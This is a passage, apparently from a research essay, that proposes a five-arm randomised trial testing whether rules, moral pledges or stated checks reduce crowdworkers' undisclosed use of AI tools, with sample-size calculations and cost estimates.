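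This calculation leaves out side effects. The direct request in 2023 made summaries slightly less complete, and if a pledge did the same, the loss in quality could matter more than the time the pledge takes. But if contaminated answers do active harm, preventing one is worth more than the price of replacing it.

### A trial that could answer the question

The registered trial now under way appears to combine its moral appeal with a fine, so a further trial would need to separate the two. It could randomly assign workers to five versions of a writing task:

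| Arm | What workers see besides the task |
|---|---|
| No text | Nothing |
| Plain rule | "Write each answer yourself, without AI tools." |
| Moral pledge | The rule, and "I give my word that I will follow this rule," with a box to tick |
| Stated check | The rule, and "We compare typing records with finished answers." |
| Combination | The rule, the pledge and the check |

Comparing the second arm with the first shows the effect of the information. Comparing the third with the second shows whether a promise adds anything, and comparing the fifth with the fourth shows whether a promise still helps when workers expect a check. The check should carry no fine, since Le Maux and Necker found an effect without one, and the researchers must actually do the checking.

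The researchers should measure quality the same way in every arm, using typing records, gold questions that workers can't recognise, and graders who don't know which text a worker saw. The consent form has to say that the page records typing. This warns workers in every arm a little, so the stated check will probably look less effective. Workers' own reports of AI use shouldn't count as an outcome.

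In Bhanot's experiment, all borrowers went through the same six screens, and those given a pledge saw it only on the seventh, so people who left earlier could not have been reacting to it. A labelling trial should also keep everything before the pledge or reminder identical, and should report how many people leave after seeing each text.

A test of whether the effects last should have workers return for several sessions over a few weeks. In each group given a text, half the workers would see it every session and the other half only in the first. The difference in the final session matters most to a company.

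The number of workers depends on the size of the effect. For a yes/no outcome, with the usual 5 percent significance level and an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference, the number needed in each arm is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two contamination rates. For a fall from 28 to 22 percent, roughly what the average oath would achieve, this gives 7.85 × (0.2016 + 0.1716) / 0.0036, or about 810 workers per arm. Five arms would need about 4,050.

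| Difference to detect | Workers per arm |
|---|---|
| 28% to 16% | 180 |
| 28% to 22% | 810 |
| 25% to 22% | 3,100 |

The last row matters most for pledges. If the plain rule lowers contamination from 28 to 25 percent and the pledge lowers it to 22, a trial with 810 workers per arm can show that the pledge works better than no message, but probably not that it works better than the rule. The same problem arose in the megastudy's comparison of its best oath with its plainest one.

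Imperfect detection increases the required sample size further. If the researchers catch 80 percent of AI-written answers and wrongly flag 5 percent of human ones, a true fall from 28 to 22 percent looks like a fall from 26 to 21.5 percent. Detecting that takes about 1,400 workers per arm, and more if people drop out between sessions or the study makes several comparisons at once.

A large developer could still afford such a trial. With 3,100 workers in each of the rule and pledge arms and 810 in each of the others, four ten-minute sessions at £10 an hour would cost about £57,500 in wages. A company with a smaller budget could run only the rule and pledge arms for about £41,000 and answer the question that the existing experiments leave open.
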